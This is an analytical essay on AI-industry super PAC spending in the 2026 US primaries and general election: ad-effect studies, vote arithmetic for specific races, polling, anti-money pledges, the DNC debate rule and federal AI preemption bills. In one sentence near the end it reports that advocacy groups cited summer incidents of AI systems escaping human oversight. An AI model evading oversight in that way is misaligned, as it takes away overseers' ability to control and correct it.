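The evidence for this exception is weaker than the theory behind it. It consists of seven estimates from five earlier studies, with an average effect of 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4 points, so the results are consistent with no effect. Three very large and imprecise estimates from a single study pull the average up. The two most precise estimates are much smaller, at 1.4 points for a mail campaign and 0.4 for recorded phone calls. None of the seven estimates is for television or online ads.

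One of the new experiments took place in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, a competitive race for an open seat. Kalla and Broockman found that people who talked with a canvasser at their door about six weeks before the vote were 11 points more likely to support the group's candidate when surveyed a week later. In the last week of the campaign, the estimated effect was still 9 points, but by then it was too imprecise to rule out zero. Persuasion can therefore change many minds in a primary, but talking with voters at their doors is more demanding than running the ads on which super PACs spend most of their money.

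In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) report 59 experiments with 49 ads and 34,000 people, run over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed some people a real campaign ad and others a car insurance ad, then asked how they planned to vote. Seeing one campaign ad moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones.

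Ads from super PACs and similar groups did no better than ads from candidates, but in the earlier experiment by Ridout and colleagues, an attack worked better when it seemed to come from an unfamiliar group. An ad's sponsor may matter less when viewers already have firm opinions of the people in it, as they did of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which could help explain the difference.

This study is a poor guide to House primaries for the same reason. Even during the primary season, it measured how people planned to vote in November, so it can't show whether an ad would move a Democrat from Nida Allam to Foushee. It also measured the effect of one more ad on people who might already have seen dozens. Coppock and colleagues note that if each further viewing has about the same effect, a whole campaign could have a large one.

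In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2021) tried to measure the effect of advertising over a whole campaign. They compared ads with results in more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, including 3,859 for the House. Their stricter method compares neighboring counties in the same state that lie on opposite sides of a television market's border. Such counties tend to have similar voters, but their residents see different numbers of ads, so if their votes change differently, the ads are probably the reason.

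An advantage of 100 airings in the last two months was worth the following:

| Office | Gain in vote share per 100 extra airings |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 points |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 points |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points |
| House | 0.08–0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points |

Ads have more effect when voters know less about the candidates. In surveys, 47% of people could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 15% for presidential candidates. The ads worked mostly by persuading people rather than by raising turnout among one party's supporters.

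Sides and colleagues excluded primary ads, but the pattern they found and Kalla and Broockman's theory both suggest that an ad should have at least as much effect in a House primary as in a general election. Primary candidates are often even less familiar to voters, who also can't use party to choose between them.

Large groups may also do better than these averages. Hewitt et al. (2024) found that it is hard to predict which ads will persuade people, that testing ads first helps, and that the gains go mainly to campaigns with enough money to run the best ads widely. A super PAC with tens of millions of dollars can afford both the tests and the airtime.

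### How many votes $1.6 million could move

In North Carolina's 4th district, Foushee beat Allam by 1,171 votes, or about one percentage point. If 586 voters, or about 0.5%, had switched from Foushee to Allam, Allam would have won.

Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Foushee. In the 2016 cycle, American campaigns spent about $2.75 billion to air 4.25 million television ads, or about $647 an airing, according to figures that Sides and colleagues cite. At that price, $1.6 million buys nearly 2,500 airings. If those ads had the effect found in House elections, they would raise a candidate's share by 2.1 to 2.3 points, or about 2,400 to 2,600 votes taken from the rival. That is more than four times as many as Allam needed.

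The estimate rests on several assumptions, some generous to the ads and some not:

- *A primary works like a House general election.* The effect is probably larger in a primary, for the reasons above.
- *All the money bought television time at the 2016 average price.* Some of it surely went to production and other kinds of advertising, prices have probably risen, and stations can charge super PACs more than they charge candidates. But the ads would still have been enough at any price up to about $2,800 an airing.
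- *The measured effect is accurate.* At the low end of its 95% confidence interval, the prediction falls to about 1,200 votes, still twice the number needed.
- *Allam's side would have spent the same either way.* Foushee was about a million dollars behind before Public First's late spending, so part of the money only closed a gap. That doesn't reduce its effect, as long as each extra airing counts about equally.
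- *The spending cost Foushee nothing.* Allam attacked her for accepting help from AI donors, and some voters may have switched to Allam because of it.

A second method produces a similar result. Public First would have needed to reach about 42,000 of the district's primary voters with mail as effective as the campaign in Kalla and Broockman's collection that had a 1.4-point effect. Recorded calls, which had a 0.4-point effect, could not have moved enough votes even if they had reached every primary voter in the district.

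Allam would more likely than not have won if Public First had stayed out. But the race was so close that Foushee's advantages as an incumbent or the $600,000 another committee spent on her side could also have decided it, and a better week for Allam's volunteers could have changed the result.

### Wider margins and larger sums

The same arithmetic applies to other races with AI money. The last column gives the highest average price per airing at which the money would still have bought enough ads to decide the race. It is the most useful column because it doesn't depend on knowing what an airing cost in 2026.

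| Spending | Voters who had to switch | Predicted shift at $647 an airing | Highest price at which it was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Foushee, $1.6M | 0.5% | 2.1–2.3 points | About $2,800 |
| All outside groups for Bean, $7.1M more than for her rival | 2.5% | 9–10 points | About $2,500 |
| Think Big for Bean, $1.1M | 2.5% | 1.5–1.6 points | About $400 |
| Think Big against Bores, $8.2M | About 2% | 11–12 points | About $3,600 |

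The predictions of 9 points or more can't be taken literally, because they assume leads of at least 11,000 airings and the largest lead in the House data was about 7,400. Chicago and New York are also among the country's most expensive television markets, so an airing there costs far more than average.

In Illinois's 8th district, which Bean won by about five points, the outside groups together may well have spent enough to decide the race. The AI industry money from Think Big was probably too small to decide it without the larger sum from AIPAC-tied groups.

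New York's 12th district is harder to judge, because AI donors spent more for Bores than against him. The same research predicts that Micah Lasher would have won by more if both networks had stayed out. Lasher's own outside support brought the two sides' spending closer together. When large opposing sums roughly cancel out, the result can be close to what it would have been without ads, even if both sides' ads worked. Some voters whom the attacks drove away from Bores also probably went to one of the six other candidates, which would mean the attacks helped Lasher less than the table suggests.

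Most of this spending was too small to overturn much larger margins. A candidate who wins by 20 points would lose only if 10% of voters switched. At 2016 ad prices and with the effect found for House races, a rival would need an advantage of 11,000 to 12,000 airings, costing more than $7 million. Think Big spent $10.6 million supporting 16 Democrats, an average of about $660,000 each, which would buy roughly one point of vote share. That can save an incumbent in serious trouble, but one who is well ahead would probably win without it.

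Even a very large sum can fail to defeat a candidate. Fairshake spent $10.3 million against Stratton, who had Governor JB Pritzker's money on her side, and she still won. Sides and colleagues estimate that gaining a vote through television costs about $200 in Senate general elections. At that rate, Fairshake's spending should have been worth about 50,000 votes. The ads may have reduced her margin even though she won.

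For the same reason, the Stratton and Foushee races are consistent with each other. The same research can predict that $1.6 million changed one result and that $10.3 million failed to change another, because the effect depends on the size of the gap the money has to close.

### Candidates who never run

Election results don't show whether money kept people from running. A city council member thinking about challenging an incumbent in Congress might see Leading the Future's announced $125 million, or the ads against Bores, and decide not to run. The group would then need to spend little or nothing, and the incumbent's easy win would appear to have had nothing to do with money. Some of Fairshake's 74 favorites may have been favorites partly because stronger opponents had stayed out of the race.

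If Fairshake's money discourages serious challengers, its win rate could be a better measure of power than it first appears. A group that did this would have many easy wins and few close races, as Fairshake does. But a group that merely picked safe incumbents would have the same kind of record, so the results can't show whether Fairshake deterred anyone.

The 2026 primaries offer some evidence against a strong deterrent effect. Eight Democrats ran in Illinois's 8th district, and eight were on the ballot in New York's 12th. Brad Lander challenged an incumbent whom Fairshake had supported two years earlier. After New York voted, Axios wrote that candidates who favor AI safety rules were "far from silenced". But open seats attract many candidates in any year, and people who run despite a threat are probably those least afraid of it.

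It may also be too early for the AI groups to have had much effect on who runs. Many candidates in the spring primaries had to decide whether to run before they could see how Leading the Future would campaign against someone it opposed. A better test would compare the number of experienced challengers in 2028 primaries in districts where these groups support the incumbent with the number in similar districts where they don't.

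Potential candidates could also draw the opposite lesson from New York. In his concession speech, Bores said "the example set here tonight was very much not the one they intended". The Information, a technology news outlet, called the result a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future, because its attacks had turned an otherwise sleepy race into national news. A little-known legislator might accept millions of dollars in hostile ads for that much attention, though few could count on getting it.

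## How voters reacted and whether Democrats should refuse the money

Support from an AI super PAC might hurt a candidate if its attacks could help one. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Voters plainly disliked AI and disliked data centers even more, but there is much less evidence that they punished candidates for who funded the ads supporting them. Democrats nonetheless began to argue over whether to refuse the super PACs' support.

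### Polls on AI and on AI money

AI was unpopular before most of the primaries. Fortune (2026) reported in March that registered voters liked it less than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, which 38% viewed favorably and 56% unfavorably. A January poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 55% of voters in states with close Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its growth (*Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*). Opinion on data centers changed fastest. Americans opposed them by 71% to 21% in a Heatmap News poll cited by Common Dreams, after splitting almost evenly a year earlier.

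Two other polls asked about political money rather than the technology. *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Politico poll in May found broad skepticism of both the AI and crypto industries. In the second poll, 41% of respondents said special interest groups in general had too much political influence, 23% called their role balanced and 12% said they had too little, according to BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms*.

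Politico's pollsters also had people choose between hypothetical candidates. A repost of the article, Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), says that respondents were much less likely to pick a candidate backed by a group that wanted looser AI rules than one backed by a group that wanted stricter rules. Candidates backed by climate groups also did better. People therefore seem to have objected more to what a group wanted than to outside support itself. That is bad for Leading the Future but not necessarily for Public First, although respondents might have been less friendly to a group that wanted stricter rules if they had known that people at an AI company were funding it.

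The harshest result came from the Data for Progress poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, which all had close Senate races. Three-quarters said that help from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to support a candidate. A quarter said they would switch parties to support someone who took a strong stance against AI companies and data center construction, according to *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026). Guardrails Action, an advocacy group allied with Guardrails Alliance, published the poll in October. Charles Blaettler, the political director of Guardrails Alliance, said AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC". Common Dreams put the comparison with AIPAC in the headline of *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026).

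The sponsor campaigns against AI money, and the wording probably inflated the result. If the question was about accepting a donation, as Landymore's account suggests, it described an illegal gift, which sounds worse than ads that a candidate neither asked for nor controlled. The question about switching parties combined AI companies with data centers, so it's unclear which of them people minded.

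In the actual primaries, though, only one of the candidates backed by Leading the Future had lost by early July, according to CNBC. That doesn't refute the poll, because most of these candidates were favorites and few voters knew who had paid for the ads. But candidates could usually take the help without suffering for it.

### Candidates who ran against the money

Ravi Mangla of the Working Families Party told Moore that candidates "need to confront the dark money spending head on", and several did, with mixed results.

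| Candidate | Contest | What they campaigned against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nida Allam | North Carolina 4th, primary | AI money supporting Valerie Foushee | Lost by one point |
| Junaid Ahmed | Illinois 8th, primary | Corporate money in the race | Lost by about five points |
| Robert Peters | Illinois 2nd, primary | Crypto spending | Finished third |
| Juliana Stratton | Illinois Senate, primary | Crypto donors behind attack ads | Won |
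| Alex Bores | New York 12th, primary | AI money attacking him | Lost by four points |
| Annie Andrews | South Carolina Senate, general | Her opponent's ties to data centers | Won by 4.4 points |
| Will Lawrence | Michigan 7th, general | AI companies and data centers | Won |

Allam, Ahmed and Bores all lost Democratic primaries in which an AI network spent more than $1 million against their interests. The message may still have gained them votes, since none of them lost badly. Bores's race was a poor test of the message, because he had more AI money on his side than against him.

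Andrews and Lawrence had an easier argument because each was running against a Republican. Lawrence's opponent, Representative Tom Barrett, had taken contributions from technology executives and voted to stop states from regulating AI, according to In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. In Democratic primaries, by contrast, candidates backed by AI money often favored AI rules too. Micah Lasher, for example, had cosponsored the law that made Bores a target.

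AIPAC suffered the largest defeat of this kind. Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Senate primary in August even though AIPAC and its affiliates spent nearly $30 million to help Haley Stevens, and he won the seat in November. His victory supports Mangla's advice about outside money in general, but neither AI network spent in that primary.

### The retreat in the autumn

By late October, only about $3 million (5%) of the two AI networks' roughly $59 million in direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's calculations from FEC records and independent race ratings. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. According to Stan, it spent about $10 million on the general election and finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

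Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro, organizers at the progressive group Make the Road Action, say in their In These Times article that Leading the Future pulled back because it feared its support would hurt candidates.

That may well be part of the reason, but the network had others. Its money probably had more effect in primaries. A network that needs allies in both parties also risks angering one of them whenever it enters a race that could decide control of Congress. Fairshake, the crypto network, also made most of its late House endorsements in safe seats, though it was willing to spend elsewhere, including $13.5 million against an independent Senate candidate in Nebraska.

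Altman's remark is harder to dismiss, since his company's president was one of Leading the Future's biggest donors. But most of the network's candidates had won, so he may have meant that the spending was damaging the industry's reputation or failing to produce the laws it wanted, rather than losing elections.

### What happened in November

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Its Republican arm and Building the Future, its super PAC for data centers, spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her opponent, Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%, as Sataua reports. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) puts the spending on Graham at nearly $4.1 million and notes that some of it paid for ads in her primary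 runoff.

The day after the election, White counted 12 competitive races with a known winner. Crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of them. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, but about $64 million of the losing total went to crypto groups' failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

The pattern is simpler for the AI money alone. The table covers competitive races in which the two networks or their allies spent money, and it counts their spending in the primaries.

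| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8M for Graham (R) | Andrews (D) |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $0.3M for Moskowitz (D); Public First: $0.9M for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $0.6M for Flint (R) | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $0.5M for Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance: $0.6M against her | Davis (D) |
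| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $1.0M for Marques (R) | Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $0.6M against Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $1.0M for Rutinel (D) | Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $0.3M for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R), over an independent |

Six of the seven races were between a Democrat and a Republican, and Democrats won all six. Jared Moskowitz and Manny Rutinel won backed by AI money. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republicans it had supported in Florida and Alabama also lost.

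So party explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress and even took a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000 for the Republican. Llerena and Oshiro point out that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost, including six of the eight who got the most from its executives. If most of those who lost were Republicans, the strong Democratic year could also explain this.

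Anger over data centers is a stronger alternative to the money as an explanation for the South Carolina result. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. In a Wall Street Journal poll that Llerena and Oshiro cite, 56% of voters called data centers a key issue in their choice for Congress. AI itself had ranked near the bottom of voters' concerns in June, but a data center can raise a household's electricity bill. Andrews's nickname for Graham linked the complaints about donors and data centers, so it isn't possible to say how many people voted against each. Still, a backlash that moved just over 2% of voters from Graham to Andrews would have been enough to change the result.

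The race in California's 34th district is better evidence of a backlash within the party. Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat with a reputation as friendly to the technology industry, lost to a progressive in what the news outlet Punchbowl called an "AI proxy battle". The national swing toward Democrats can't explain his defeat. But this was one race, and incumbents also lose for local reasons.

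### The pledge to reject Leading the Future

QuitGPT, which organized a consumer boycott of ChatGPT, asked politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than 50 organizations, including the climate group Sunrise Movement and the campaign finance group End Citizens United. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York signed the pledge. More than 170 organizers and staffers also addressed the party's dispute over AI money in a letter.

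Markey wrote that Congress would not find the will to pass AI laws "unless we reject every penny from Leading the Future". But the network's super PACs can't legally give money to candidates. A politician who signs can turn down the network's endorsement, leave its questionnaire blank and denounce its ads, but the network has a First Amendment right to run them anyway.

The pledge also names only one network. QuitGPT says it chose the AI super PAC that is the biggest and has the most prominent Trump donors. A signatory could therefore still welcome Public First's help, so the pledge would not have helped Allam. Voters of Tomorrow, a youth group that endorsed the campaign, complained of "proxy wars between AI companies" and wanted AI money out of politics altogether. To address that complaint, a pledge would have to cover both networks.

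Opponents of such pledges reply that if only one side refuses help, the other benefits. Supporters of AI rules might well refuse it on principle while their opponents kept accepting it. Foushee would probably have lost if Public First had stayed out of her race, and without the network's $13.2 million, Bores would have had far less support against Think Big's attacks.

Opponents also say that a candidate can't stop independent spending, which weakens their first objection. Refusing the ads hurts a candidate only if it persuades a friendly group to stop spending, and a group that wants the candidate to win has good reason to ignore the request. The pledge therefore does most candidates little harm, and its main effect is to make it embarrassing for others to accept the network's support.

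### Agreements between rivals

The "People's Pledge" is meant to keep candidates from having to refuse the money alone. Candidates who sign it agree to reject independent spending by corporate and dark-money groups and urge their rivals to do the same. It is modeled on an agreement between Elizabeth Warren and Scott Brown in the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race. If an outside ad helped one of them, that candidate's campaign would pay half the ad's cost to a charity chosen by the other. Neither could order a super PAC to stop advertising, but any ads it ran would cost the candidate it supported money.

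This works only if every serious candidate signs, and the candidate who expects the most outside help has the least reason to sign. In Illinois's 8th district, outside spending favored Melissa Bean over Ahmed by 43 to 1, so she would have given up far more than he would by signing.

Troy Jackson of Maine adopted the People's Pledge in 2026 and still won a Senate seat, but the voluntary pledge did not keep AI money out of the race. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent $810,000 supporting his opponent, Senator Susan Collins.

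### The Democratic National Committee's rule

In 2022 and again in 2023, the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party's presidential nominating process, refused to let its resolutions committee vote on dark money in primaries. But in August 2025 the DNC passed a resolution from its new chair, Ken Martin, to eliminate "unlimited corporate and dark money" from the presidential primary, starting in 2028.

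A task force gave Martin its recommendations in late June 2026. The resolution had called for a report at the summer meeting in August, but the DNC did not present one. According to *The DNC Fight to Ban Dark Money in Presidential Primaries* (Moore, 2026), an official said other panels were still considering the proposal and described the task force's work as "brainstorming".

The outcome came on November 23. To take part in the party's 12 presidential debates, candidates must sign a pledge whose terms appear in DNC's *2028 Democratic Primary Process*. It works in four steps:

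1. A rival campaign reports an ad by a super PAC or a 501(c)(4).
2. The DNC decides whether the pledge covers it.
3. If the ad promotes a candidate, that candidate must denounce the spending. If it attacks a candidate, all of that candidate's Democratic rivals must.
4. The DNC keeps anyone who misses the deadline out of the debates until they comply.

Unlike QuitGPT's pledge, this one treats all donors' super PACs alike, so a candidate with support from Public First's Democratic arm would have to denounce it too. It also binds all the candidates at once, so none has to worry about refusing alone. That worry has led candidates to abandon earlier refusals. Otterbein (2026) notes in *DNC limits 2028 primary candidates' ties to big-money groups* that President Obama's team came to promote a super PAC supporting him in the 2012 campaign, and that Joe Biden's campaign publicly dropped its opposition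 to super PACs in 2019.

However, the rule requires very little of a candidate. The DNC supplies the wording of the denunciation, and a candidate has to denounce each group only once. The group can then spend any amount on the same candidate without affecting their place in the debates. *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money* (Schneid, 2026) reports that experts questioned the rule's enforcement and effectiveness.

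The pledge also does not cover corporations, limited liability companies, trade associations or labor unions (Moore, 2026, *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money*). An AI company could therefore buy television ads under its own name, and nobody would have to denounce them. Canvassing, text messages and robocalls are exempt no matter who pays.

Rahmanan (2026), in *Progressives have seized the DNC's rulebook*, objects that the party has turned a progressive demand into a test for every candidate, while leaving candidates free to benefit from money they condemn. The complaint about hypocrisy is fair, but the demand is no longer only a progressive one. The DNC (2026) lists supporters including Representative Jason Crow of Colorado, a more moderate Democrat, and the former party chair Jaime Harrison, as well as Warren and Bernie Sanders.

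Sanders wants the party to extend the rule to House and Senate races, where the AI groups have spent their money so far. That would be harder, because the DNC doesn't control any debates that congressional candidates need to enter. In July Moore suggested that state parties could instead require candidates to repudiate dark money before using party resources. Such a rule could deny a candidate some help from the party, but a super PAC could make up for the loss. Parties in Arizona, North Carolina, New Mexico and Massachusetts have adopted resolutions on the issue.

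### What the law could change

The DNC says it has no legal authority to ban super PACs. The leaders of the Congressional Progressive Caucus's PAC want Congress to ban them, but the courts would almost certainly strike down such a law under Citizens United and SpeechNow.

Faster disclosure faces fewer legal obstacles, since both rulings upheld disclosure. Congress could require a super PAC to name its large donors in the same 24- and 48-hour reports that list its spending. That would have exposed AIPAC's role in Illinois before the vote, but not who gave to Public First's nonprofit. To reveal those donors, Congress would have to make groups trace election money back to its original source, as Democrats have proposed for years in the DISCLOSE Act. The Supreme Court requires disclosure rules to be narrowly tailored, so a law that exposed every donor to a nonprofit, including people who never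 paid for election work, would be vulnerable in court. Any bill would also have to get past a Senate filibuster and President Trump's veto.

Public financing would give candidates money to answer attacks without a super PAC of their own. The Supreme Court has allowed it since 1976 as long as candidates can choose whether to take part. But in 2011 the Court struck down an Arizona system that gave candidates extra public money when an opponent or an outside group outspent them. A program can therefore match small donations but can't increase its payments in response to a super PAC's spending.

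The For the People Act, which the House passed in 2021, would have added $6 in public money for every $1 in small donations. Ignoring the bill's cap on public money, a candidate would have needed almost $1.2 million in small donations to reach the $8.2 million that Think Big spent against Bores. Few House candidates could raise that much in small donations, but a smaller sum would still pay for some reply.

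A constitutional amendment, which the DNC's 2025 resolution called for, could overturn Citizens United and let Congress limit outside spending directly. It wouldn't need the president's signature, but it would need approval from two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and 38 states, which would require many Republican votes. Congress would then have to pass the limits. Maine's cap on donations to super PACs could bring a narrower change sooner, but only if the Supreme Court takes the case and upholds the cap.

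## Whether the money changes what lawmakers do

After its 2024 spending, the crypto industry won one of the two laws it most wanted, and the Senate blocked the other. By December 2026, Leading the Future had not won a federal law overriding state AI laws, and the main AI bills in Congress had moved away from the idea. These donors care more about policy than about any one seat. But even when a lawmaker votes the way a donor wants, the money may not have changed the vote, because the lawmaker may have already agreed with the donor.

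### Crypto's victory and its defeat

The usual precedent is the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law that Trump signed eight months after the 2024 election. Democratic support for it wavered in early May 2025, when all the Senate's Democrats and three Republicans voted to block the bill, according to Public Citizen's *Democrats Unite in Vote to Deny Advancement of GENIUS Act*. Opposition had grown because a stablecoin from Trump's own crypto company let him profit from transactions, White writes in *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate*. Ruben Gallego of Arizona, whom crypto super PACs had supported with $10 million the year before, was among those who voted to block the bill.

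The Senate advanced the bill only 11 days later, The Intercept (2025) reported. Sixteen Democrats, including Gallego, voted for it. According to White, the Republican leader, John Thune, had promised Democrats that they could amend the bill on the floor, and Avichal Garg, a crypto investor and donor, had warned that if Democrats abandoned it, "they will get 0 dollars going forward". The bill needed 60 votes and got 66, so any seven of the 16 Democrats could have stopped it, and a donor would not have had to sway many senators.

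The GENIUS Act, a stablecoin bill, passed the Senate in June by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, whom Fairshake had supported just as heavily, voted yes (Fortune, 2025). But so did Cory Booker and Raphael Warnock, neither of whom had been on the ballot in 2024 (White, *GENIUS Act (stablecoin bill) has passed the Senate*). In the House, 102 Democrats joined 206 Republicans in voting for the bill, according to CBS News. It needed only about ten of those Democratic votes to pass.

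On the same day, 78 House Democrats voted for the Clarity Act, the industry's larger bill. Two days earlier, Fairshake had announced that it had $141 million for the 2026 elections and promised an "aggressive, targeted strategy", according to Axios' *House passes sweeping crypto market structure bill* (2025). Yet 71 had backed a similar bill in 2024, so the industry gained only seven Democratic votes on its main cause.

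Trump's crypto businesses probably kept that number down. Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut said he had "really intended to be a 'yes'" but voted no because Republicans refused to add rules on conflicts of interest, according to Roll Call's *House passes three crypto bills with varying Democratic support* (2025).

The Clarity Act failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15, 2026. It needed 60 votes and lost 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) attributes the result to entrenched Democratic opposition. The bill was still pending in mid-November, when Daodu considered its chances in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026).

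The vote came seven weeks before an election in which Fairshake was spending heavily. If fear of its money reliably swayed Democratic lawmakers, it would probably have swayed them then.

The crypto industry got much of what it wanted without Congress. Moore lists friendly regulators, favorable executive orders and the end of enforcement cases against companies such as Coinbase. After the Senate defeat, the two financial regulators could keep writing crypto rules on their own, as PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) points out, although a later administration could change those rules. These gains came from the industry's alliance with Trump and had little to do with spending in Democratic primaries.

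### How far money explains the votes

In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether crypto money predicted how 212 House Democrats voted on the two bills. They added up donations and super PAC ads from three election cycles, starting with 2022. Their model also accounts for each member's ideology, the share of Hispanic residents in the district, and the share of households there with incomes above $200,000.

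Each additional $1,000 was associated with a 0.2% increase in the odds of a yes vote on GENIUS and a 0.1% increase on Clarity. For a member otherwise equally likely to vote either way, an extra $100,000 would be associated with a rise in the chance of a yes vote from 50% to about 55% on GENIUS, and to between 52% and 53% on Clarity. Four-fifths of the Democrats had received less than $100,000, so the predicted difference is small for most of them. The Clarity result also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

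The larger problem is that the model leaves out how members had previously voted on crypto. Donors had good reason to support Representative Ritchie Torres, for example, who cosponsored the House version of the Clarity Act and would have voted for it without their help. Without records like his, the model's estimate of the money's effect will be too high.

Ferguson and two of the same colleagues dealt with this problem better in an earlier study of Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank Act, the bank regulation law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. For each extra $100,000 a member received from the financial industry, the odds of later voting to weaken the law were 13.9% higher. Since all of them had originally voted for the law, this is closer to evidence that money changed positions. It isn't proof, because banks may have given the most to members they already expected to waver.

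Some Democratic senators had also taken the crypto industry's side before the 2024 election. Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption* lists 11 members of the Democratic caucus who voted that year to overturn a rule on how banks account for customers' crypto. Booker and John Hickenlooper of Colorado voted for that measure and later for GENIUS. Mark Kelly of Arizona supported the 2024 measure but not GENIUS.

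### AI preemption since 2025

The House passed the budget bill with the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, three months before Leading the Future launched. Senate rules keep most provisions unrelated to the budget out of such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee made compliance with the moratorium a condition of broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that tally suggests, since even Ted Cruz, who had promoted the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

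Moore reports that Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 calling for a federal approach that would preempt the AI laws 38 states had enacted that year, and that Leading the Future wanted a framework in line with it. But an executive order can't repeal state laws by itself, so the network still needed Congress.

The White House's priorities changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better at hacking than any before it, in April 2026. Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that officials had spent the previous months dismissing AI's risks to national security and trying to preempt state safety laws.

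In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined safety rules with preemption. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thought its "sweeping preemption" made it harmful on balance. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

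Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding federal standards that states could exceed. They cited incidents that summer in which AI systems had escaped human oversight.

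By December 4 there were three major proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
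| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". None had become law. As long as Congress passes nothing, the state laws stay in force, which Leading the Future set out to prevent. Public First doesn't yet have the federal rules it wants, but the debate has moved in its direction.

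Its money is unlikely to be the main reason. The White House moved in the same direction, and by December it was in effect deciding which advanced models companies could release. Mythos and the summer's incidents explain that shift better than ads in a few congressional races do.

By October, Anthropic was asking for weaker AI regulation than some lawmakers were proposing. That month Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood. Alex Bores is among the critics he links to, even though Anthropic's employees had given money to support Bores's campaign.

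### The Democrats whom the AI networks helped

Public First seems to have supported Valerie Foushee because of her existing position on AI. She had her role on the House Democrats' AI commission and her position on data centers before the network began spending. She is not among the lead sponsors of the December proposals, but that is weak evidence about the money's effect, since most members who support a bill don't write it.

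Melissa Bean has had no chance to vote on AI and could not do so before January 2027. The best guide to what she would do about preemption is still her 2009 attempt to weaken states' power over banks, which came long before Think Big supported her.

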